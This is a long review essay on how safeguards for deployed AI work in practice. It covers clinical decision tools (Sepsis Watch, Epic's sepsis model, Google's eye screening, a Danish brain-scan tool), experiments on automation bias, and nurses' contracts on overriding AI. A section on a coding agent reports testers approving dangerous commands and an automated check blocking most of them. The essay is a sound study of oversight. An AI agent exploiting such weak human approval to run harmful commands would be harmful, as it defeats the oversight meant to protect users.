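People describing their work in an interview leave out much of what they do out of habit. A nurse may not mention taking the same photograph three times, because retaking blurred photographs is routine. Researchers who spend days in the clinic can see this happen, time it and ask about it. They can also see what people do when a system fails in a way that nobody foresaw, which an interviewer would not have known to ask about. But fieldwork is slow and usually covers only a few sites.

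### What builders of expert systems left out

The anthropologist Diana Forsythe used this method to study builders. Starting in 1986, she spent years in American laboratories that built expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human experts. Several of these systems were for medicine. In *The Construction of Work in Artificial Intelligence* (1993), Forsythe reports that when she asked the builders what their work consisted of, they talked about solving problems and writing code. But she had watched them spend much of their time in meetings, answering messages, supervising students and raising money. They tended not to count this as real work, although the laboratories could not have run without it.

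The builders took a similarly narrow view of the experts' work. They typically got their rules by interviewing an expert, often only one, and rarely watched that expert at work. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), Forsythe argued that such interviews capture what experts can put into words but miss the routines they take for granted. For example, a doctor explaining how to recognise an infection might list symptoms and tests but not mention that a nurse usually phones when a patient looks worse, so a system based on that interview would not account for the call.

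Watching people at work does not guarantee a better design, however. Forsythe later worked on a computer system to explain migraine to patients. The team did fieldwork among doctors and patients, but Forsythe concluded in *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996) that the system still reflected the doctors' view of what patients needed to know.

Today's models learn from data instead of the handwritten rules used by the builders Forsythe studied, but data can leave out routines too. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. Patients with asthma had usually gone straight to intensive care, which improved their chances, but the model did not account for this. Someone who had watched the hospital admit patients could have explained the pattern.

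Forsythe's findings support the theory that builders rely on their own idea of how the work is done. But Forsythe studied what builders noticed about work, not how much weight they would give a safeguard such as training or override.

### Sepsis Watch before its launch

Elish also studied the Sepsis Watch alert at Duke University Hospital as its builders prepared to launch it, conducting about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation on the wards. Two physicians had proposed the project in 2016 to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, an in-house group of about 15 staff. The team spent the first year obtaining and cleaning patient records. It then trained the model on 80% of 51,697 hospital admissions and kept the rest for testing.

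Sepsis Watch uses laboratory results, vital signs and medications to sort patients into four groups: no risk, low risk, high risk and septic. The builders designed it for a tablet or other handheld device so that nurses could keep moving around the hospital. A clinician could add a patient to a watch list, which kept track of treatments, chart reviews and visits.

The builders thought a lot about conditions on the ward. Nurses had dismissed 63.4% of the alerts from an earlier warning system at Duke, and clinicians often told Elish they worried about alarm fatigue. The team consulted doctors, nurses and the hospital's IT department from the beginning, and it ran the model silently before launch. It also set a modest goal of managing sepsis better, not necessarily reducing deaths.

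After reading a draft of Elish's paper, one of the project's leads cautioned that the silent test had shown only that the model could predict a first episode of sepsis in patients at Duke University Hospital who had not yet moved to intensive care. Using it at another hospital, or on other kinds of ward, would require further validation, the lead said. This was a builder recommending local validation without being prompted by a survey question.

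Elish found that the team's lead physicians understood how much work it would take to get staff to accept the alert, while the machine learning researchers perhaps underestimated it. If so, the gap at Duke was between two professions on the team that built the system, and a survey that counted them all as developers would not have shown it.

The builders and clinicians also had different worries about the model's lack of explanations. The researchers called the model "totally uninterpretable" and concluded they had to test it even more rigorously. Some physicians worried that nurses would have to interpret the alert without the right training. One nurse told Elish that numbers are "only as good as the one who's interpreting them". The nurse expected the alert to be more useful to new nurses than to experienced ones.

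### How nurses carried the warnings to doctors

Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018. Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins then studied how staff used it and published their findings in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). The hospital had its rapid-response nurses monitor the scores. These nurses normally go to patients elsewhere in the hospital whose condition suddenly worsens. When Sepsis Watch rated an emergency patient as high risk, a nurse phoned the doctor in charge, who decided whether to start treatment.

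This arrangement disrupted the usual relationship between the two professions. A nurse from another team was now telling a doctor that the doctor's own patient might have sepsis, based on a score that neither could explain. Data & Society, the institute that published the research, describes how the nurses smoothed over this reversal of rank and chose strategically how to present each score. They also did *emotional labour*, managing their own and other people's feelings as part of the job. Elish and Watkins call all this *repair work* because it mends the working relationships that a new system has broken. The nurses did most of it, and it often went unnoticed.

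Some of the protection was part of the design. The watch list kept track of chart reviews, so the builders evidently expected someone to compare the score with the patient's record. The phone call was also planned. But the nurses had to work out for themselves how to keep busy doctors listening, and this probably protected patients in two ways:

- It countered alert fatigue. A doctor who comes to resent the calls may stop acting on them, and then even an accurate warning is useless.
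- It made override better informed. A doctor who doubts a score can ask the nurse what has changed in the patient's condition, but can't ask a pop-up window.

A safeguard that nobody has written down is easy to remove by accident. A manager who thinks the nurses only pass on scores might replace their phone calls with automatic messages to save money, or give them more patients to watch. Repair work can also go wrong, since a nurse who expects an irritable response may put off an urgent call. Elish and Watkins's fieldwork can show how warnings led to action, but not how many deaths the nurses' tact prevented.

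Duke's builders opened their project to an anthropologist before launch and discussed the findings. They missed some of the work that their alert would create even though they were looking for problems, which suggests that they lacked knowledge more than concern for the ward. They also had advantages that most companies lack, since physicians helped lead the project and the emergency department belonged to the same health system.

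### Rejected photographs in Thai clinics

A safeguard that Google built into its eye-screening system caused problems in the clinic. The system looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million patients with diabetes but only around 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an *MIT Technology Review* article from April 2020. Nurses there photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, which can take up to 10 weeks. Google's model was more than 90% accurate in tests and could in principle give a result within 10 minutes.

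*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports on observations and interviews with nurses at 11 Thai clinics, conducted over eight months alongside a trial of the system's accuracy. Emma Beede was a researcher at Google Health, so the builder was studying its own product.

As a safeguard, Google's system rejected photographs that fell below a threshold for image quality. Blurs and dark areas can hide signs of disease, so a model that grades a poor photograph may miss retinopathy. The study's original rules required automatic referral to an eye specialist for patients whose photographs were rejected.

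In the clinics, however, nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review, gives rejection rates of 8% to 39%, presumably because conditions varied between clinics. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs. Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload on slow internet connections, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

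A patient whose photograph failed had to visit another clinic on another day, which could mean losing a day's pay. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they thought it might cause hardship. Builders who looked only at the model's results would not have learned about this, because those patients would never have appeared in the data.

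The threshold for rejecting photographs may not have been too strict. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, but they may sometimes have been wrong. Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in their ability to assess the photographs. Most felt comfortable judging whether disease was present but did not know how to judge its severity. To set the threshold well, the builders would need to know how many rejected photographs came from people with serious disease, and compare the harm of missing them with the harm of unnecessary trips. They could learn about the trips from fieldwork but would need eye specialists to identify the disease.

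Google's researchers responded by changing the procedure. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, and referred only the patients who needed it. The system could still reject a photograph it couldn't assess, but the patient no longer automatically had to travel as a result. The builders' safeguard worked better once the researchers had added a control where the system was used.

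The accuracy trial gave a much more favourable picture of the same system. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, analysed 7,651 patients at nine sites. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who reread every image as a safety measure. Their false alarm rates were almost the same. The two sets of findings are compatible because a system can recognise disease very well and still keep patients waiting all morning. In the trial, 31.5% of patients received a referral, but that figure combines disease, poor eyesight and unusable photographs, so it does not show how many referrals the threshold caused.

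The nurses had hopes for the system as well as complaints. Several said that doctors dismissed their readings of the photographs, and they wanted to use the AI's results to prove themselves right. "They don't believe us," one explained. These nurses saw AI as a way to gain standing, whereas theories about professional status usually predict that skilled workers will resist it to protect the standing they have.

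Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, argues that nurses and patients could have prevented these oversights if the builders had learned about the clinics' routines before deployment. This is convincing for the lighting and internet connections, which anyone could have checked in a day's visit, but less so for problems that appear only when people use the system under pressure, such as nurses steering patients away from a study. Google's researchers also found and published the problems during a supervised study, before the system was in widespread use.

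Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* has since recommended testing AI in real clinics, designing it around the people who use it, and monitoring its performance after launch. Google says the eye-screening model has now supported more than 600,000 screenings. Google's blog posts can show that its builders recognise these safeguards, but not how well clinics are applying them.

### Negotiating the limits of a brain-scan tool in Denmark

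Builders and clinicians can also settle what a system may do before anyone relies on it. *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) follows such a negotiation at a Danish hospital from 2019 to 2024. The system, Apollo, analyses brain scans during the examination and marks those that look urgent, for example because of a possible stroke. The research included about 60 hours of observation, six interviews and three workshops. Maria Bach Nielsen, who did most of the fieldwork, also managed projects for Cerebriu, the company that makes Apollo. That gave Nielsen access to both sides but a stake in the project.

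Clinicians insisted early on that Apollo could help them decide which scan to look at first but must not make diagnoses. One radiologist wanted "an extra pair of eyes" but said "it shouldn't speak for us". Clinicians worried that someone would have to verify every alert, however busy the shift, and that the hospital might later blame them for not acting on one. The head of radiology wanted to settle the legal questions before anyone discussed putting Apollo into use.

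The developers worked within these limits. In September 2020 they drafted a first workflow with clinicians and the hospital's innovation staff. Two months later, the group decided to judge Apollo by how it affected the flow of work as well as by numerical measures. Training for the first pilot presented Apollo as a way to support prioritisation without replacing clinical judgement.

Early in the pilot, in January 2022, staff sent 11 patients' scans to Apollo, and after an hour it had not finished analysing any of them. Manual uploading had failed to transfer one type of image that is critical for detecting strokes, a problem that had little to do with the model's accuracy. Switching to automatic transfer solved it. During earlier observations, a hospital IT technician had remarked that the connection always fails, but never the scan itself.

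Other difficulties were about attention. A neuroradiologist wanted Apollo on a separate screen because opening it among the existing windows would disturb a layout that helped with concentration. The red marking for urgent cases was stressful, and Apollo sometimes kept flagging scans that a doctor had already reviewed. The neuroradiologist thought the ranking would be useful on busy shifts but not when only one or two brain scans were waiting. A single questionnaire item about Apollo's usefulness would have missed this distinction.

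At a workshop in 2023, a radiographer asked who would be responsible if a neurologist acted on a mistaken flag. A senior neurologist replied that the decision stays with the doctor. Habli and colleagues criticise this arrangement for exposing clinicians to blame, but in Denmark the clinicians wanted to keep the decision, so the developers did not have to push responsibility onto them. Apollo did not display its reasons at the first training session, and one radiologist objected that doctors would still have to go through the whole scan themselves.

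The limits may also leave urgent scans waiting in the queue, because if doctors are free to ignore Apollo's flags, nobody is accountable for overlooking one. Nielsen and colleagues could not test this because Apollo had not entered routine use by the end of their fieldwork. The group was still planning a trial in which Apollo would be active one week and inactive the next.

Evidence from routine use suggests that clinicians need some way to question an AI system to have meaningful control over it. Nielsen and colleagues summarise a study in which Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2022) found that radiologists developed ways to check AI output against their own judgement rather than simply trusting or rejecting it, though not all of them had the means to do so.

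### Banks and software teams

Published accounts of researchers watching loan officers or fraud analysts work with AI are hard to find. Banks have good reasons to keep observers out, since customers' finances are confidential and a description of how analysts catch fraud could help criminals. But some questions about banks are difficult to answer without watching staff work. For example, mortgage staff at the Dutch bank with the traffic-light system would be unlikely to admit in an interview that they gamed it, so a researcher would have to watch them do it or examine records of the changes.

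Software work is easier to observe because much of it happens on a screen. In *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 developers use a coding agent on 33 unsolved problems in software projects they had contributed to. The developers solved about half. They did better if they gave the agent one step at a time rather than a whole problem at once, and if they worked with it to improve its output. They had trouble deciding when to trust its answers and working with it on testing.

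Reviewing the agent's work at each step is a deployment-side control, and in this study it was associated with better results. It may not have caused them, because the developers chose their own approach, and those who worked in steps may have been more skilled or had easier problems. Coding agents have since improved so much that a programmer can leave one to work for hours, which makes checking every step much less practical. People who know a researcher is watching may also review code more carefully than they would alone and on a deadline.

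### How far a few sites can generalise

The Duke site shows that some builders care about what happens on the ward, but a single site cannot show how common they are. Findings about one product also may not apply to another.

Comparing sites helps separate local problems from general ones. Poor eye photographs, for example, also occur outside Thailand. In a US study reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care clinics were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. The specialist clinics employed a trained photographer, while medical assistants took the photographs in primary care. This suggests that training the people who take the photographs could prevent many rejections, though the two kinds of clinic may have differed in other ways.

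The choice of product can matter just as much. Retinal Physician describes a test of eight eye-screening systems on the same set of patients in London. The systems wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of screenings of patients with no visible disease. One clinic could therefore have a manageable number of false alarms while another, with identical staff, cameras and lighting but a different system, had far too many.

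The sites that researchers get to see are also a biased sample. Duke's team welcomed an anthropologist, Google sent its own researchers to look for problems, and Cerebriu let one of its staff publish an account of a troubled pilot. Builders who pay little attention to the conditions in which their systems are used have less reason to do any of this. Fieldwork therefore probably makes builders look more attentive to deployment-side controls than they usually are. It may also understate how much builders overlook, since even Google's researchers had not anticipated the effects of dimly lit rooms, and a company that never visits a clinic would probably miss more.

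## Experiments and usage records: do the favoured safeguards work?

Surveys, interviews and fieldwork cannot measure how much harm a safeguard prevents, so they cannot show whether builders underrate it. Researchers have to test the safeguard, for instance by planting errors in an AI system's advice and counting how many its users miss.

Even these tests seldom directly measure harms such as death and injury. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients. Most of the evidence is therefore about whether decisions were correct.

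### A sepsis model tested on one hospital's patients

Hundreds of US hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test of it in 2021. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays (about 6.6%).

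Two rates determine how useful such an alert is. *Sensitivity* is the share of septic patients it flags, and *specificity* is the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone. With the threshold the researchers used, sensitivity was 33% and specificity about 83%. In 1,000 typical stays, this means:

- Sepsis develops in 66 stays and not in the other 934.
- The alert flags 33% of the 66, which is 22 cases, and misses 44.
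- It also flags 17% of the 934, which is 159 false alerts.
- Of the 181 stays with an alert, 22 involve sepsis, or about one in eight.

Stays without sepsis outnumber those with it by 14 to 1, so even with a specificity of 83%, false alerts far outnumber true ones. The 22 true alerts also overstate the benefit, because doctors were already treating most of those patients and only about 5 had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to look into 181 alerts to find the 5 patients whose treatment the model might have improved.

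Epic, which built the model, disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company replied that the study had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. The two sides had also counted different cases. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A model can therefore pass the builder's test and fail the hospital's even when both sets of calculations are correct.

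Later tests suggested a more basic fault. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when given only data from before patients received tests or treatment. It may have been detecting doctors' own suspicions. The first version used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection.

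Results also varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues report that the first version scored between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside tests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A good result at one hospital would therefore have been weak evidence that the model would work well at another.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version is trained on each hospital's own records and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, the second version outperformed the first at every site. The table shows their results at two of the sites per 1,000 stays, with thresholds that catch 60% of cases.

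| Per 1,000 stays | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, Michigan | Version 2, Emory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 66 | 41 | 35 |
| Cases flagged | 22 | 25 | 21 |
| Cases missed | 44 | 16 | 14 |
| False alerts | 159 | 163 | about 60 |

The two Michigan columns are not strictly comparable because the studies defined sepsis differently, and the later one left out patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count. Still, the second version flagged a much larger share of Michigan's sepsis cases with about the same number of false alerts. Emory had far fewer false alerts with the same product.

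Local validation has therefore been proven to find faults that a builder's own tests missed. Its effect on deaths is unknown, and it protects patients only if somebody acts on the result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version of Epic's model, while 95 used the second. The main repair was a redesigned model, which only Epic could provide.

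The evidence for post-deployment monitoring is thinner. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews of what happens to clinical AI after development. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring, but they contained little evidence from systems in routine use and did not settle how large a decline in performance should trigger action. They may also agree on monitoring partly because they draw on the same studies. Most US hospitals say they monitor most of their predictive models, but it is unclear how much harm this prevents.

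### What dismissed alerts can show

Hospital records show how often staff dismiss alerts, but not whether they were right to. Nurses at Duke, for example, may have been right to dismiss most of the alerts from the hospital's earlier warning system. With Epic's first model at Michigan, about 88% of alerts were false, so a nurse with perfect judgement would have dismissed about 88% of them. A nurse who dismissed 88% at random would have had the same override rate but missed about 88% of the real cases that the model flagged. To tell the two apart, a hospital has to link each dismissal to what later happened to the patient.

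Wong and colleagues calculate that staff using the second version would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours cut the total substantially, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

These numbers show how many false alarms nurses would face, which makes alert fatigue likely but doesn't measure it. Measuring it directly would require testing whether people get worse at recognising a true alarm as alarms accumulate. Anthropic has run an experiment of this kind with programmers.

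### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers can measure it by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

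The physicians with flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. About 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these physicians reliable at rejecting bad advice. It can't show that the training was useless, or that AI made the physicians worse than they would have been alone, because every group had both AI and training.

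Experience gives users some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

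Both experiments included far more AI errors than a good product would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of a real system that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). In 32 observations, pathologists were less accurate after seeing the AI's output, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Those 12 are a tenth of the wrong predictions, so the pathologists resisted bad advice much better than the radiologists had. But most of the protection came from the system's accuracy, because so little of its advice was wrong.

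Laboratory results may also exaggerate how readily doctors defer to AI in a real clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in routine care, checked whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This suggests that the doctors weren't copying wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would do with a wrong assessment.

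### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

Clinicians often ask for explanations to help them tell good advice from bad. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether citations help. Forty-six physicians, nearly all of them qualified dermatologists, each answered 16 questions. They then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

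The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The effect of the citations depended on whether the AI was right.

| Situation | No source seemed to support the AI | At least one source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 34.0% (17 of 50) | 76.9% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 92.0% (23 of 25) | 34.8% (8 of 23) |

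The second row rests on only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so questions with misleading sources may have been harder. Even so, the drop is large. Clinicians in Zurich wanted explanations to give them a result that made clinical sense, and the drop is a warning about that preference, because a wrong answer can also make clinical sense and is then harder to reject.

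*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises evidence that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. This suggests that an explanation protects patients only if it makes the advice easier to check, for instance by pointing to a test result the doctor can look up.

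A simple warning may help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 students acted as clinicians classifying tissue samples, and warning them about the AI's errors made them less likely to adopt its bias. But the students were sorting coloured cells for an invented disease, so the result may not apply to doctors on a ward.

### Rejecting advice that was right

People can also override good advice. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* recorded what clinicians did when their first diagnosis differed from an AI system's. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of 499 cases and were right in 95.9% of those. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 31.7%. Professors who specialised in ear disease did better when they rejected the AI's diagnosis, but were still right in only 11 of 26 cases. In some of the cases where clinicians rejected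 the AI's diagnosis and were wrong, the AI was probably wrong too.

In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined images of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis. Experts were more likely than others to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one despite correct AI advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists who gained nothing on average from AI help, because they gave its output too little weight. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them by one measure.

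If people sometimes accept bad advice and sometimes reject good advice, a person using an AI system may do no better than the AI alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 US clinicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Clinicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they asked the AI for a second opinion and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the results section, or 90% according to the abstract. Either way, the difference between the AI alone and the clinicians using it was not statistically significant.

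Everett and colleagues also noticed that when the AI was given a clinician's answer first, its supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards that answer. A clinician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may only be getting their own opinion back. Only the builder can properly fix this, for example by having the model finish its analysis before it receives the clinician's answer.

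Reviews reach a similar result. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that Liu and colleagues analysed 52 studies and found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams of clinicians and AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 studies, apparently the same one, as finding that such teams did no better than AI alone.

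These findings are evidence against human review as a way to catch errors, but only where the reviewer has the same information as the AI. In most of these experiments, the reviewer and the AI worked from the same image or written case. Written cases leave out what staff learn at the bedside, so experiments that use them probably underestimate what a nurse or doctor could contribute on a ward.

### Loan officers who overrule a credit model

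There is far less published evidence on lending than on medicine, and it is much harder to establish whether loan officers improve on a credit model, partly because a bank learns the outcome of only some overrides. The bank can count the defaults among applicants whom an officer approved and the model would have refused, but it never finds out how many applicants would have repaid if the officer had not overridden the model and refused them.

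A bank that looks only at the approvals could be misled, because an officer who is good at spotting reliable borrowers whom the model has undervalued may also turn away many good customers on a hunch. Running a new model in the background, as Dutch banks must, does not solve the problem, because the bank still sees repayments only from people who received a loan. For a fair test, a bank would have to lend to a random selection of the applicants its officers wanted to refuse, and accept the losses.

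Fraud teams can similarly miss their own mistakes. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert about a stolen card, the cardholder will probably complain, but with a money laundering alert there may be no customer with a reason to complain, and the mistake may never appear in the bank's records.

### How often programmers approve a coding agent's requests

A coding agent may ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone does not show that users are careless, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

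Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a request is dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

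The results also come close to a direct measurement of alert fatigue, because the testers became less careful as requests accumulated. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Adding human approval to the automated check would have made little difference. The check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 6 of the 116 it missed, which would have raised the total to 943.

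The testers had little to lose, however, because they weren't working on their own projects. A programmer whose mistake could delete a customer database may read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since customers can get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. Still, its records from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But sessions weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, so the work may have differed between them.

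Programmers are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. This is evidence that they paid attention to the plans, but not that they prevented harm, because a programmer may reject a plan for being clumsy rather than dangerous.

Experience changes how programmers supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

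Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most interruptions may therefore have been about getting the work done, and they don't show that programmers would notice a dangerous command in time. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

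In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The builder supplies auto mode, but it is a deployment-side control because it acts while the agent is in use. Anthropic's scepticism about manual approval therefore led it to replace one deployment-side control with another.

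### When human review is worth having

Whether human review helps depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer catches, and how many of its correct answers the reviewer rejects. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly rejects 2% of its correct answers. The reviewer prevents 50 wrong decisions and causes 18. If a better system is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same reviewer prevents 10 wrong decisions and causes about 20.

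A builder can therefore reasonably expect human review to lose value as a system improves. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If the 10 errors the reviewer catches would have killed patients and the 20 new ones lead to unnecessary blood tests, the review is clearly worth having. To judge whether review is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know which errors its staff catch as well as the overall accuracy.

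The evidence best supports builders' doubts when one person must quickly approve a long series of outputs without any information that the AI lacks. The forms of training and explanation that researchers have tested do not reliably fix this problem. The same doubts apply when builders add a clinician's sign-off at the end of a process and count it as protection.

The doubts have much less support when the reviewer can examine the patient or has time to question a whole plan. Mortality was lower after quick confirmation of alerts from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which is consistent with a benefit from bedside review but does not prove one. Local validation has stronger evidence than either sign-off or explanations, and the results from Michigan give builders no reason to be sceptical of it. Frontline users also ask for staffing and incident reporting, but there is too little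 experimental evidence to say whether builders undervalue them.

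## Disputes, contracts and rule-making

Survey respondents can call the ability to override an AI system essential without giving anything up. A union that bargains for it may have to accept lower pay, and a hospital that grants it gives up some control. Contracts and regulations therefore show what people ask for when they have something to lose. They can also mislead, because negotiators may demand more than they need, and a clause about AI may protect jobs as much as patients.

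### What nurses have won

About 15,000 New York City nurses went on strike on 12 January 2026. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), calls it the largest and longest nurses' strike in the city's history and reports that the resulting contracts contain AI safeguards for the first time. The nurses also struck over staffing, pay, health benefits and violence at work, so the strike does not show how much they would have given up for the AI clauses alone.

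Nurses at Montefiore, one of the hospital systems involved in the strike, may use their clinical judgement to override AI-generated decisions about patient care, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Nurses Say They Have A Tentative Deal To End Nearly Month-Long Strike* (2026). NewYork-Presbyterian, where more than 4,000 nurses were on strike for six weeks, agreed to a similar provision. *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital* (Schreiber, 2026), a socialist critique of the union, quotes a further clause on job losses. If AI directly reduces the number of employees, the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith" how to avoid this, but the hospital does not promise to keep anyone.

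In July, NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) accused Montefiore of planning to use AI-powered software to replace nurses who review insurance denials. A right to override an AI system would protect these nurses' judgement only while they kept their jobs.

Other contracts give nurses a say before a system arrives:

- At the University of California, nurses will have a central role in selecting, designing and validating new technology, according to a summary by their union, the California Nurses Association. Becker's Hospital Review's *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract* lists involvement in selection and design but not validation.
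- Mission Hospital in North Carolina agreed in 2024 not to use AI without the union's approval, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The hospital did not respond to the publication.
- Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won their first AI protections in autumn 2026, as reported in Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

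Nurses at Munson Hospital in Michigan bargained over AI before the hospital had bought any AI note-taking or diagnostic tools for nursing. James Walker, one of their negotiators, told Interlochen Public Radio that a badly fitted blood pressure cuff could put a false reading in the record and lead to a wrong decision (*As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital*, 2026). His example probably drew on experience with cuffs, but the nurses were not reacting to an AI failure they had encountered. Munson's chief nursing officer, Jenn Standfest, replied that AI could reduce the paperwork that contributes to burnout, and that the hospital wanted to use it "where it makes sense".

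Nurses want the power to override AI even though they may take the blame if they use it wrongly, which the theory of incentives and blame does not explain. Professional identity and experience of systems that leave no room for judgement are better explanations. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, 29% reported being unable to override AI with their own judgement, and 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI.

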